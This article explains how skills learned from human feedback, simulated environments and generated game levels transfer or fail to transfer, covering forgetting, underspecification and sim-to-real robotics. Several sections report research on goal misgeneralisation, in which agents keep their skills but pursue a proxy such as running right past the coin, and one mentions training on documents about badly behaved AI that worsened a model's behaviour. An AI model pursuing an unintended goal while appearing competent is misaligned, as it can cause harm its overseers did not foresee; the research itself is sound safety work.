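# Transfer and abstraction limits of training AI on human feedback and simulation

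## Training signals from people and simulators, and what transfer means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn much of what they can do from people and from simulations. People write example answers or judge which of two answers is better. In simulated settings such as video games, physics engines and copies of websites, a program attempts a task thousands of times and gets a score for each attempt. These methods helped produce the chat assistants that follow instructions in ordinary language and the agents that operate software for users. With both methods, a skill that seems reliable in training can weaken or disappear when conditions change, and sometimes the system keeps the skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers study these problems in terms of transfer, which is how training on one task affects performance on another, and abstraction, which is whether the system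 has learned something general enough to reuse.

The system being trained is nearly always a neural network, a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. When a network chooses actions, researchers call it a policy. It takes in what the agent observes and outputs the next action. For a game agent, the action might be a step to the right, and for a language model, it is the next fragment of text. Training changes the weights, and training methods differ in where they get the information about how to change them.

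### Examples, comparisons and scored practice

The most direct training signal is an example answer written by a person. Given a request, such as one for five ideas on how to regain enthusiasm for a career, the person writes what a good assistant would say. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely in response to that request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI describe doing this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text and often ignored what users asked for. They hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts with written answers.

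Imitation learning requires someone who can demonstrate the behaviour. It is hard to demonstrate a backflip by controlling a simulated robot's joints, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons for training. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The agent then trained in the simulator using the reward model's scores, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what it did. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time.

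This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it also works on text. For example, a person might read two summaries of a landlord's letter and pick the better one. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model on them, and then ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Their contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

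A model can also be trained on scored attempts without a person judging each one. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical arrangement. The environment is a working copy of a holiday-rental site, with listings, prices and filters. The task consists of a prompt, such as a request to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for certain dates, and a grader that checks the final answer. One complete attempt, from the first page view to the score, is called a rollout.

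A common way to turn scores into weight changes is to run several rollouts of the same task and compare them with each other. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, give the formula for the size of the push that each rollout receives:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose a model tries the rental task eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the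 comparison. Environment builders therefore look for tasks that a model solves some of the time.

Developers now use all of these signals on the same language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides their roles roughly as follows: examples teach the format of a dialogue and the basics of following instructions, human preferences shape style and other qualities that are hard to write down, and reinforcement learning improves performance on problems whose answers a program can check. These roles overlap in practice. Barber and Denain found that laboratories also use successful rollouts from simulated environments as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

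### Transfer and forgetting

Measuring transfer takes two copies of the same model. One copy trains on task A and the other does not, and both then attempt task B. If $s_B$ is the success rate on B (or the average score, where the grader gives partial credit), transfer is the difference:

$$T_{A \to B} = s_B(\text{with training on } A) - s_B(\text{without it})$$

A positive number is more impressive the further B is from A. An in-domain test uses new tasks from an environment the model trained in. An out-of-domain test uses a new environment, which may involve different observations, actions and background knowledge. Deciding which kind a test is takes some judgment. Liu and colleagues would count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain, and a move from shopping to mathematics as out-of-domain.

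Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small language models in one text-based environment at a time and then tested them in five. A few of the models' scores, out of 100, show the range of outcomes.

| Training environment | Test | Model size (parameters) | Without training | With training | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | Household chores | 3 billion | 13.19 | 91.81 | +78.62 |
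| Household chores | Web shopping | 3 billion | 15.30 | 21.86 | +6.56 |
| Household chores | Questions answered with a search engine | 3 billion | 23.66 | 23.50 | −0.16 |
| Grid-world navigation | Web shopping | 7 billion | 28.59 | 10.25 | −18.34 |

The household agent became very good at household chores. About a twelfth of that gain appeared in the shopping environment, and none in the search environment, where a change of 0.16 is too small to mean anything. The bottom row shows negative transfer, because the model would have shopped better without the extra training. Xi and colleagues attribute the fall to the list of available actions that the grid world supplies at every step. The agent came to depend on this list, which the shopping site doesn't provide. But the same grid-world training raised the model's score in a crafting game from 33.63 to 39.25. A transfer figure therefore describes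 a pair of tasks, and one good or bad figure is weak evidence of how general a training environment is.

Training on human feedback can transfer too. Ouyang and colleagues found that their model followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. They tested this informally and did not report a success rate.

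Forgetting is the loss, during later training, of something a model could already do. Liu and colleagues report a clear example. Their starting model almost never completed a task in WebShop, a simulated online store. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning there raised its success rate to 34.4 percent. They then trained it on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, and its WebShop success rate fell to 15.0 percent. That is a loss of 19.4 points, or 56 percent of the rate before Sokoban training. Papers report both kinds of figure, and the relative one usually looks larger. The two tasks don't contradict each other, but they share the same weights, and the later updates didn't include any shopping score.

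Ouyang and colleagues also observed forgetting. After RLHF, their model did worse than plain GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on, and human raters liked the results at least as much.

The size of the damage varies. When Xi and colleagues took a model fully trained in the store and trained it further on the crafting game, its shopping score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Their model had trained on shopping until it stopped improving, whereas Liu and colleagues' model had trained for only twenty steps, and a half-learned skill may be easier to lose. The models and the second environments also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the amount of training explains the difference.

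### Three forms of abstraction

An agent that transfers well has presumably learned something that does not depend on the details of its training tasks. What it learned can take several forms, and an agent may have one without the others.

The simplest is ignoring irrelevant details in an observation. To slice an apple, a household agent needs to know where the apple and the knife are, but not the colour of the wall. Liu and colleagues tried to teach this directly by adding useless details, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to what the agent read in roughly half of its training rollouts. The tasks and the scoring stayed the same. With these additions, success in the store after Sokoban training was 24.8 percent instead of 15.0. This halved the drop in success, though the model still shopped worse than before it had seen Sokoban. The result is what one would expect if the agent had learned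 to pick out the relevant facts, but success rates can't show what a network has stopped attending to.

Another form groups many small actions into a procedure that works as a unit. To look something up, for example, an agent picks the important words out of a request, sends a short query, reads the results, and narrows the query if they are poor. In the experiments of Xi and colleagues, training on search-engine questions raised shopping scores by 7.67 points for the smaller model and 18.48 for the larger one. In their transcripts, the untrained agent pasted the customer's entire request into the store's search box, while the trained agent searched for the key details and found the right product, which may explain the gain. An agent trained on household chores and then given search questions repeated nearly the same query until it failed. The transcripts are selected cases, but they fit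 the scores.

The last form is a principle that can decide cases nobody listed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose training examples express preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The principle "prefer what is affordable" explains those preferences and also helps with a choice between two forms of transport, which a list of cheeses doesn't.

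### Why the training data do not settle the rule

The cheeses also fit other explanations. Li and colleagues chose them to be equally consistent with a liking for American things, and they could also reflect opinions about cheese with no broader principle behind them. Any learner that works from a finite set of cases faces this difficulty, and a smaller example shows why.

An agent starts on square 1 of a seven-square corridor, numbered from the left, and earns one point for reaching a coin on square 7. The rule "go to the coin" moves the agent towards the coin, whichever side it is on, while the rule "go right" always moves it right. In this corridor, both rules take the agent six steps to the right and earn one point. Even if a designer generated 100,000 corridors of different lengths, the two rules would give the same action on every square and the same score on every level, as long as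 the coin stayed at the right-hand end. Training uses those actions and scores, which provide no basis for selecting one rule over the other.

If the agent now starts on square 4 and the coin is on square 2, following "go to the coin" takes the agent two steps left and earns a point, while following "go right" takes it three steps right to a wall and earns no point.

Testing on held-out corridors would not have exposed the problem, because those corridors would also have had the coin on the right. Both rules score perfectly on any in-domain test, however large. *CoinRun* (2023) expresses this as an equation between two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. Because they are equal on the training levels, the best policy for one is also the best policy for the other. Only levels where the two goals call for different behaviour can separate them,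 and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these "distinguishing levels". The corridor example simplifies a video-game experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agents generally went right.

Human judgments are ambiguous in the same way. If the person with the landlord's letter always prefers the more accurate summary, and it always happens to be the shorter one, their choices fit "prefer accuracy" and "prefer brevity" equally well.

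*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states the argument in a general form that needs only two settings of the weights that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training arrives at then depends on chance and on the learner's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to find some rules before others. To show the effect in a language model, the researchers gave it ten worked dialogues about sums such as $j + o - 6$, each with exactly two unknown letters whose values it had to ask for. The model then coped with one unknown or three, but when given $6 + 2$, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The dialogues fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least once, then answer". The model's behaviour matched the second rule, even though the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known.

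A wrong rule can also persist through training without fitting the training data perfectly. In another of their experiments, an agent earned points for apples, lost them when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. The training data contained evidence against this behavior, since apples earned points and shields never did. But a policy that overvalued shields scored well enough over 25 steps that training did not correct it.

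D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, 3 and 7 satisfy $x + y = 10$, but so do 5 and 5. They trained sets of models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The models scored about equally on ordinary held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them, in fields that included medical imaging and language processing. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a simpler fault, in which the training data favour the wrong rule outright. One skin-cancer classifier, for instance, relied heavily on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ink predicted cancer in the training images, so a model that used it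 scored better on them.

When training data fit two goals equally well, an agent's built-in preference can favour one fairly consistently. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Its training had not ranked colour above shape. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in its way. The researchers expect agents to learn an unintended goal instead of the intended one when it depends on features the network learns more easily or provides more frequent reward.

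Prior knowledge can also determine which generalization a model learns from ambiguous data. Li and colleagues tested this with the cheese example. They trained two copies of a language model on different sets of documents, one attributing the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to attachment to America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second leaned towards pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese data, so the fine-tuning also contributed.

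It is less clear how long such an influence lasts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar test on a model comparable to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Documents about badly behaved AI systems made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. The effects of documents meant to improve behaviour did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent work. The two cheese models had only supervised fine-tuning, with no long stretch of reinforcement learning afterwards, which may explain the difference.

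## Game agents trained on generated levels

Games are convenient for measuring how well a trained skill transfers, because a program can generate thousands of new levels and score every attempt. But in most early work on game agents, researchers trained an agent on a game and reported how well it played that same game.

The best-known case is DQN, a DeepMind system from 2015 that learned Atari console games from the pixels on the screen and the score. The learning procedure was general, but each game got its own network. A few years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and searching ahead through possible moves. It used the same method for all three games, but each still needed its own trained network, and programmers had to supply the rules. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this per-game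 training, in which researchers reuse the algorithm and its settings but train the agent from scratch on each game.

A policy of this kind can fail to generalize even within its own game. Some Atari games have alternative modes that change the rules or the difficulty, and Luo and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which switching modes alone made a policy fail.

### How many levels an agent needs

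Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this narrowness with CoinRun, a simple platform game with generated levels. From a seed, one of about 4.3 billion numbers, the generator sets a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, the length and height of each, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level. The character starts at the far left, and the coin is at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt, and the agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin.

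The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also on an unlimited supply, where an agent saw about two million levels. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps and then played 10,000 episodes on levels drawn from the whole generator. The researchers did this with two networks, a small three-layer one that DQN had used for Atari and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

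| Training levels | Small network, trained levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, trained levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the small network and the deeper one both solved nearly all of their training levels but failed a third of new ones. The deeper network did better only when it had more levels to learn from. After training on 2,000 levels, it did slightly better on new levels than the small network did after training on an unlimited supply, so a better network could replace a great many training levels.

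The number of levels needed also depends on the game. One game used randomly generated mazes in which the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it. The deeper network, with a memory component added, solved 99.2 percent of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87.5 percent of new ones. The gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 CoinRun levels and tried four standard ways to reduce overfitting, which is learning details that hold only in the training data. They penalised large weights, switched off a random tenth of the network's units at each training step (dropout), and rescaled the signals inside the network (batch normalisation). They also covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, much as roboticists randomise the look and physics of a simulator. All four methods raised success on new levels.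 Combining colour patches, weight penalties and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address the same problem.

Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these. Replacing some of its chosen actions with random ones and rewarding it for less predictable choices gave similar gains.

CoinRun was one very simple game, so OpenAI followed it with a suite of 16 called Procgen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. Larger networks again did better on new levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels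 also improved scores on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning more data usually makes the training set harder to fit. The researchers attribute this to the levels varying in difficulty and so forming a curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones.

In one experiment, the researchers copied the way Atari agents are usually trained. An agent always began on the same first level, moved to the same second level if it succeeded, and started over if it failed. In most games it became competent over the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the levels, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An Atari score could also depend a good deal on memorized routes, and testing on the training game would not reveal it.

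More recent agents don't always need so many levels. In *Witness* (2026), ten steps of reinforcement learning on the fixed levels of one puzzle game raised the average number of levels completed from 1.2 to 6.4. Across the four games tested, such gains carried over to unseen boards with the same rules. The model could already solve one to three levels of each game before this training, whereas CoinRun agents started untrained. This may explain why it needed fewer levels.

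### The coin experiment

The CoinRun agents that scored 98 percent on new levels could have learned either to collect coins or just to run right. The score was consistent with both because every test level, like the corridors in the previous section, had its coin at the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and then put them in levels where the coin could be in any reachable place. The agents still jumped over gaps and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but behaves as though it were pursuing a different reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. The difference matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can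 cause harm that an incompetent one can't.

Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent has a goal or only appears to an observer to have one. They calculate how probable the agent's path is if it is trying to reach some goal, and how probable it is if the agent is only following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. They tried the test on paths of both kinds that they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that headed efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation requires a list of all possible goals, so it becomes impractical in anything much larger than a grid.

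A further experiment showed that the CoinRun agent's two connected networks had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards. The critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead, gave its highest estimates at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor, which chose the agent's actions, did not quite target the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right, away from the critic's highest estimates, in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

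Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, and more randomisation reduced this further.

Small variations from the usual case were less effective. In a maze game, the researchers trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then enlarged the region where it could appear. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, because going to the corner is still mostly rewarded when the cheese is one square away.

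In another game, agents learned to pursue a useful step towards the real goal as a substitute for it. Agents earned points by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

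Someone who already knows that the coin's position is the problem can easily add levels with randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines a way of finding levels that expose such problems automatically. Regret on a level is the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's score. Suppose that each coin is worth one point and that one level in a thousand has its coin on the left. An agent that always runs right scores zero on that level, but its average score falls by only a tenth of a percent, so training on the average hardly corrects it. Its regret on that level is the full point, so a method that trains on the levels with the greatest regret will keep returning to it.

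The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when an agent is approximately trained to perform well on average, but not when it is trained to minimise its worst expected regret. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random sampling, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret. The generator must also be able to produce levels that reveal the misgeneralisation. CoinRun's original generator never put a coin on the left, so no way of choosing among its levels would have helped.

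### Not knowing which world one is in

An agent that performs perfectly in training has nothing sensible to fall back on when it is wrong. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this results from how reinforcement learning sets up the problem. The training levels fit more than one rule, so an agent in a new level is in effect in one of several possible environments and can't tell which. Standard training ignores this uncertainty and looks for the policy that does best in the training levels.

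One example is a robot that feeds otters and must find their enclosure in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can memorize every map, so reading the map always works better and training selects that strategy. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it does so more than 5 percent of the time, looking through the windows would have been the better strategy.

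Ghosh and colleagues turned picture labelling into a game. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten labels applies. After each wrong guess, it loses one point and sees the same picture again. The episode ends when it guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended.

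An example with made-up probabilities shows how costly this is. Suppose that what the agent learned in training supports a 60 percent chance that a new picture shows a shirt, 30 percent a coat and 10 percent a pullover. Always guessing "shirt" costs nothing 60 percent of the time and 20 points the other 40 percent, for an average loss of 8. An agent that works by elimination guesses shirt, then coat, then pullover. Its average loss is

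$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5.$$

Elimination requires remembering earlier guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without memory does best by choosing each label at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here, the agent would guess "shirt" about 47 percent of the time, "coat" 33 percent and "pullover" 19 percent.

| Strategy on the example picture | Average points lost |
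|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 8.0 |
| Try the most likely label, then guess among all ten at random | 3.5 |
| Guess at random with square-root probabilities | 1.7 |
| Work by elimination | 0.5 |

In the real experiment, the elimination agent and the one that guessed at random after a first mistake both beat DQN on new pictures, although all three had performed equally well in training. Once an agent has memorised the training labels, its first guess is always right and it gets no practice at recovering from a wrong one, so the training reward doesn't favour elimination over repeating the same wrong guess.

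The general version of the argument treats a policy's expected score in testing as an average over the worlds that the training evidence leaves open:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid D)\, J_M(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $D$ is the evidence from training, $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of world $M$ given that evidence, and $J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's score in that world. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent can't directly observe which world it is in. The equation holds if the probabilities assumed before training are reasonable, which is hard to guarantee for a game played from pixels.

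The policy that maximises this average can choose actions that are not best in any single world. Imagine two equally likely worlds and three buttons. The red button earns 1 point in the first world and loses 2 in the second, the blue button does the reverse, and the grey button always gives 0. Red and blue each lose half a point on average, so an agent without memory should press grey every time, even though the best policy for each world would never press it.

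This account helps explain why randomness helped the CoinRun agents so much, since they had no memory either. It also explains why the gain is unreliable. The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent should be in a given place, but a fixed amount is the same everywhere. When the coin has been moved, the same reasoning favours touching it on the way to the wall, because the training levels never showed whether the coin or the wall earned the points.

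Ghosh and colleagues put the idea into practice by training four policies on overlapping random samples of the same levels. They penalised each for differing from a combined policy, which kept every action that at least one of the four favoured and so spread its choices across several actions when the four favoured different ones. With 200 training levels per game, the combined policy beat the standard method on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, the standard agent's test score fell during training until it was worse than acting at random, but the combined policy avoided this decline. The researchers acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent all the worlds an agent might be in.

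### Agents trained across many worlds

The elimination strategy works because the agent uses what has just happened to it. When an agent trains in enough different worlds, memorising them becomes impractical, and it does better by learning to find out which world it is in. DeepMind pursued this with XLand, a generator of three-dimensional worlds that varies the terrain, the objects, the other players and the goal. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in these worlds in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. The agents then did well, without further training, at games left out of their training, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

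*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the successor, an agent called AdA, which got several tries at each task. Objects in these tasks can combine into new ones under rules that the agent may have to discover. AdA's weights stay fixed during a test, but a memory network carries information from one try to the next, so the agent can experiment first and use what it learns later. On held-out tasks, it improved within a few tries, about as quickly as human players did. These tasks were new combinations of goals, objects and rules, but the controls, physics and task generator were the same as in training. AdA is strong evidence that agents can learn to adapt within a space of tasks built from common parts.

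Two studies from 2026 varied the training tasks or worlds to test how much variety helps outside such a space. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, agents trained on one group of tasks and then moved to another. In a control problem with continuous movements, the measured transfer gap shrank from about −0.95 to about −0.5 as the number of training variants rose from one to 1,000, where zero would mean no gap. Luo and colleagues describe a larger study with 120 combinations of data volume, variety of worlds and model size. More variety improved performance in related worlds but brought only limited gains in distant ones. Early in training, agents learned interface skills that helped across many worlds. Later, they learned mostly about particular worlds, which helped only there and in similar ones.

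Studies often find that training on many games helps with a new game after some practice on it. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) trained networks on up to 20 games to predict the next frame, then tested them on five others. Before any practice on a new game, no network predicted more than 3 percent of frames exactly. After further training on 1,000 recorded moves from the new games, networks first trained on more games made fewer errors. The study used one training run per setting and tuned its procedure on the same five games, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

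*NitroGen* (2026) reports the same kind of benefit for playing. Its model learned to imitate the players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games outside that collection, its success rate was up to 52 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch. Both models trained on the new game before the comparison, so the figure measures how much the earlier training helped and gives little indication of how well the model would play a new game without further training.

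Google DeepMind more directly tested how an agent performs in environments it has not seen before in *SIMA 2* (2025). The agent is a version of Gemini, the company's general language and vision model, fine-tuned mainly on recordings of people playing games while following written instructions. It sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and can reason in words before acting. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Without the game training, the small version of Gemini that SIMA 2 is built on completed 3.2 percent of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 percent.

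The researchers then tested SIMA 2 on two games that were not in this training: ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, and Minecraft, where they used 50 kinds of task. SIMA 2 completed at least some of the Minecraft tasks in 26 of the 50 kinds, whereas its predecessor, SIMA 1, did so in two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. People with gaming experience who were new to these games tried a subset of the tasks, and their first attempts succeeded about 19 percent of the time in Minecraft and 32 percent in ASKA. The researchers warn against ranking the agent directly against people, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly.

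Minecraft and ASKA were fairly similar to the training games. Like several of them, both involve open country, gathering materials, crafting, building and fighting, and the agent used the same keyboard and mouse. Gemini had also been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, which is one reason the researchers included the more recent ASKA. The Gunk, a story-driven game with a suction tool that none of the training games had, was less similar. With a person giving it instructions throughout, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes and worked out how to use the tool from on-screen prompts. It could also walk to named landmarks in photorealistic scenes generated by another model, Genie 3. The researchers give no success rates for The Gunk or the Genie 3 scenes.

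The game training made SIMA 2 worse at some other tasks. In relative terms, it scored 8.4 percent lower than the original Gemini model on a programming benchmark, 15.4 percent lower on competition mathematics and 19.5 percent lower on hard science questions. Scores fell even though the researchers mixed in ordinary Gemini data to prevent forgetting. They describe the losses as minor, but the science loss seems too large for that description.

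Later systems have trained on a wider range of games. *Game2Player* (2026) used a coding agent to turn web games into 568 practice environments with 3,436 tasks, and collected 307 hours of play from other AI players. According to Luo and colleagues, training on these recordings raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average progress from 30.0 to 53.1 percent on GameWorld, a separate set of 34 browser games. Some recordings came from vision-language models that looked at a paused screen before each move, and others came from programs written to play a particular game in real time. The programs' recordings were more useful for GameWorld, probably because many games require precisely timed key presses.

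The largest general models now do well even when the rules are unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim. The score measures how efficiently a player acts compared with people. Luo and colleagues list a best result of 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with the benchmark's standard software. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 percent with the standard software and 99.95 percent at the same effort setting with software that handled its earlier reasoning and conversation history differently. As in the guessing game, performance depends heavily on what the agent can carry over from its own recent experience.

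Models that do well in turn-based games lose much of this ability when the game doesn't wait for them to move. GPT-6 Astra passed 75 percent of 100 generated minigames when the game paused while the model chose its next move, and 9 percent when the game kept running. A much smaller model trained on gameplay can score higher under those conditions. Luo and colleagues report that on four other benchmarks, letting the game run cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 34.5 points to 17.6, while an 8-billion-parameter game-playing model lost 4.4 points and scored 29.5.

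## Robots trained in simulation

A robot trained in simulation usually performs worse in the physical world, which its simulator only approximates. Robotics researchers call this the sim-to-real gap. Game agents don't face it, because they are tested in the same program they practised in. Researchers accept the gap because simulated training is fast, with thousands of copies of a robot practising at once, and falls cause no damage.

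The loss comes from a mismatch between two sets of physics, which Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, expresses as

$$x_{t+1}^{\text{sim}} = f_{\text{sim}}(x_t, u_t, e), \qquad x_{t+1}^{\text{real}} = f_{\text{real}}(x_t, u_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at time $t$, $u_t$ is the command to the motors, and $e$ stands for the simulator's settings, such as the mass of each object. If the same command from the same state leads to a slightly different next state on the real robot than in simulation, the next command starts from that different state, and the differences can build up over hundreds of steps.

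### Walking and hammering

How much the mismatch matters depends on the task. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026) contrasts walking with hammering. The startup Figure used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot to walk, collecting what it described as years of demonstrations in a few hours. The policy worked on a real robot without changes. Walking suits simulation because the robot doesn't move the floor, so the simulator mainly has to model the robot's body and footing accurately.

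Real ground still varies, and slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common way to handle this. A "teacher" policy first learns to walk in a simulator that gives it almost every fact available, including the terrain, the friction and any pushes. A real robot lacks this information, so a "student" policy learns to imitate the teacher using only the recent history of its joint angles and motion sensors. It has to infer what the ground is like from how its legs have just responded. Morgenstein, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, says that four-legged robots trained entirely in simulation can now do things that researchers had thought impossible.

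A hammer moves with the hand, slips if the grip is weak and jolts the fingers at every blow, and a simulator has to get all of those forces right. Some made-up numbers show how a small error can ruin a technique. Suppose that a robot holds a half-kilogram hammer between two fingertips. The hammer weighs about 4.9 newtons, so if each finger squeezes with force $N$ and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$, it stays in place when

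$$2\mu N \ge 4.9.$$

If the simulator sets $\mu$ at 0.8, the fingers need to press with at least 3.1 newtons each. If training also rewards saving effort, the policy might settle on 3.3. On a real handle where $\mu$ is 0.6, the minimum is 4.1 newtons, so the hammer slips. The policy may have succeeded every time in the simulator, and more practice there would never reveal the mistake.

Lee illustrates the problem with a clip from a 2017 experiment. A hand that learned hammering purely by trial and error gripped the hammer more awkwardly than one that had also learned from human demonstrations. Both hands were simulated, so the clip shows how odd a learned technique can be but not how well it would work on a real robot.

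### The Rubik's Cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tested simulated training on a much harder manipulation task. They trained networks entirely in simulation to solve the cube with one five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out the solution, and the policy had to carry it out by turning the top face and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top, without dropping it.

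The pieces of a real cube rub, catch and flex, but the researchers built their simulated cube from 26 rigid pieces and only roughly matched its behaviour to a physical one. They relied on domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's settings between attempts so that a policy can't depend on any single value. Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to text in their remarks about blue walls. In an earlier project, OpenAI's researchers had chosen the range for each setting by hand, which took months of tuning. Ranges that are too narrow leave a policy unprepared for the real robot hand, while very wide ones make the task hard to learn from scratch.

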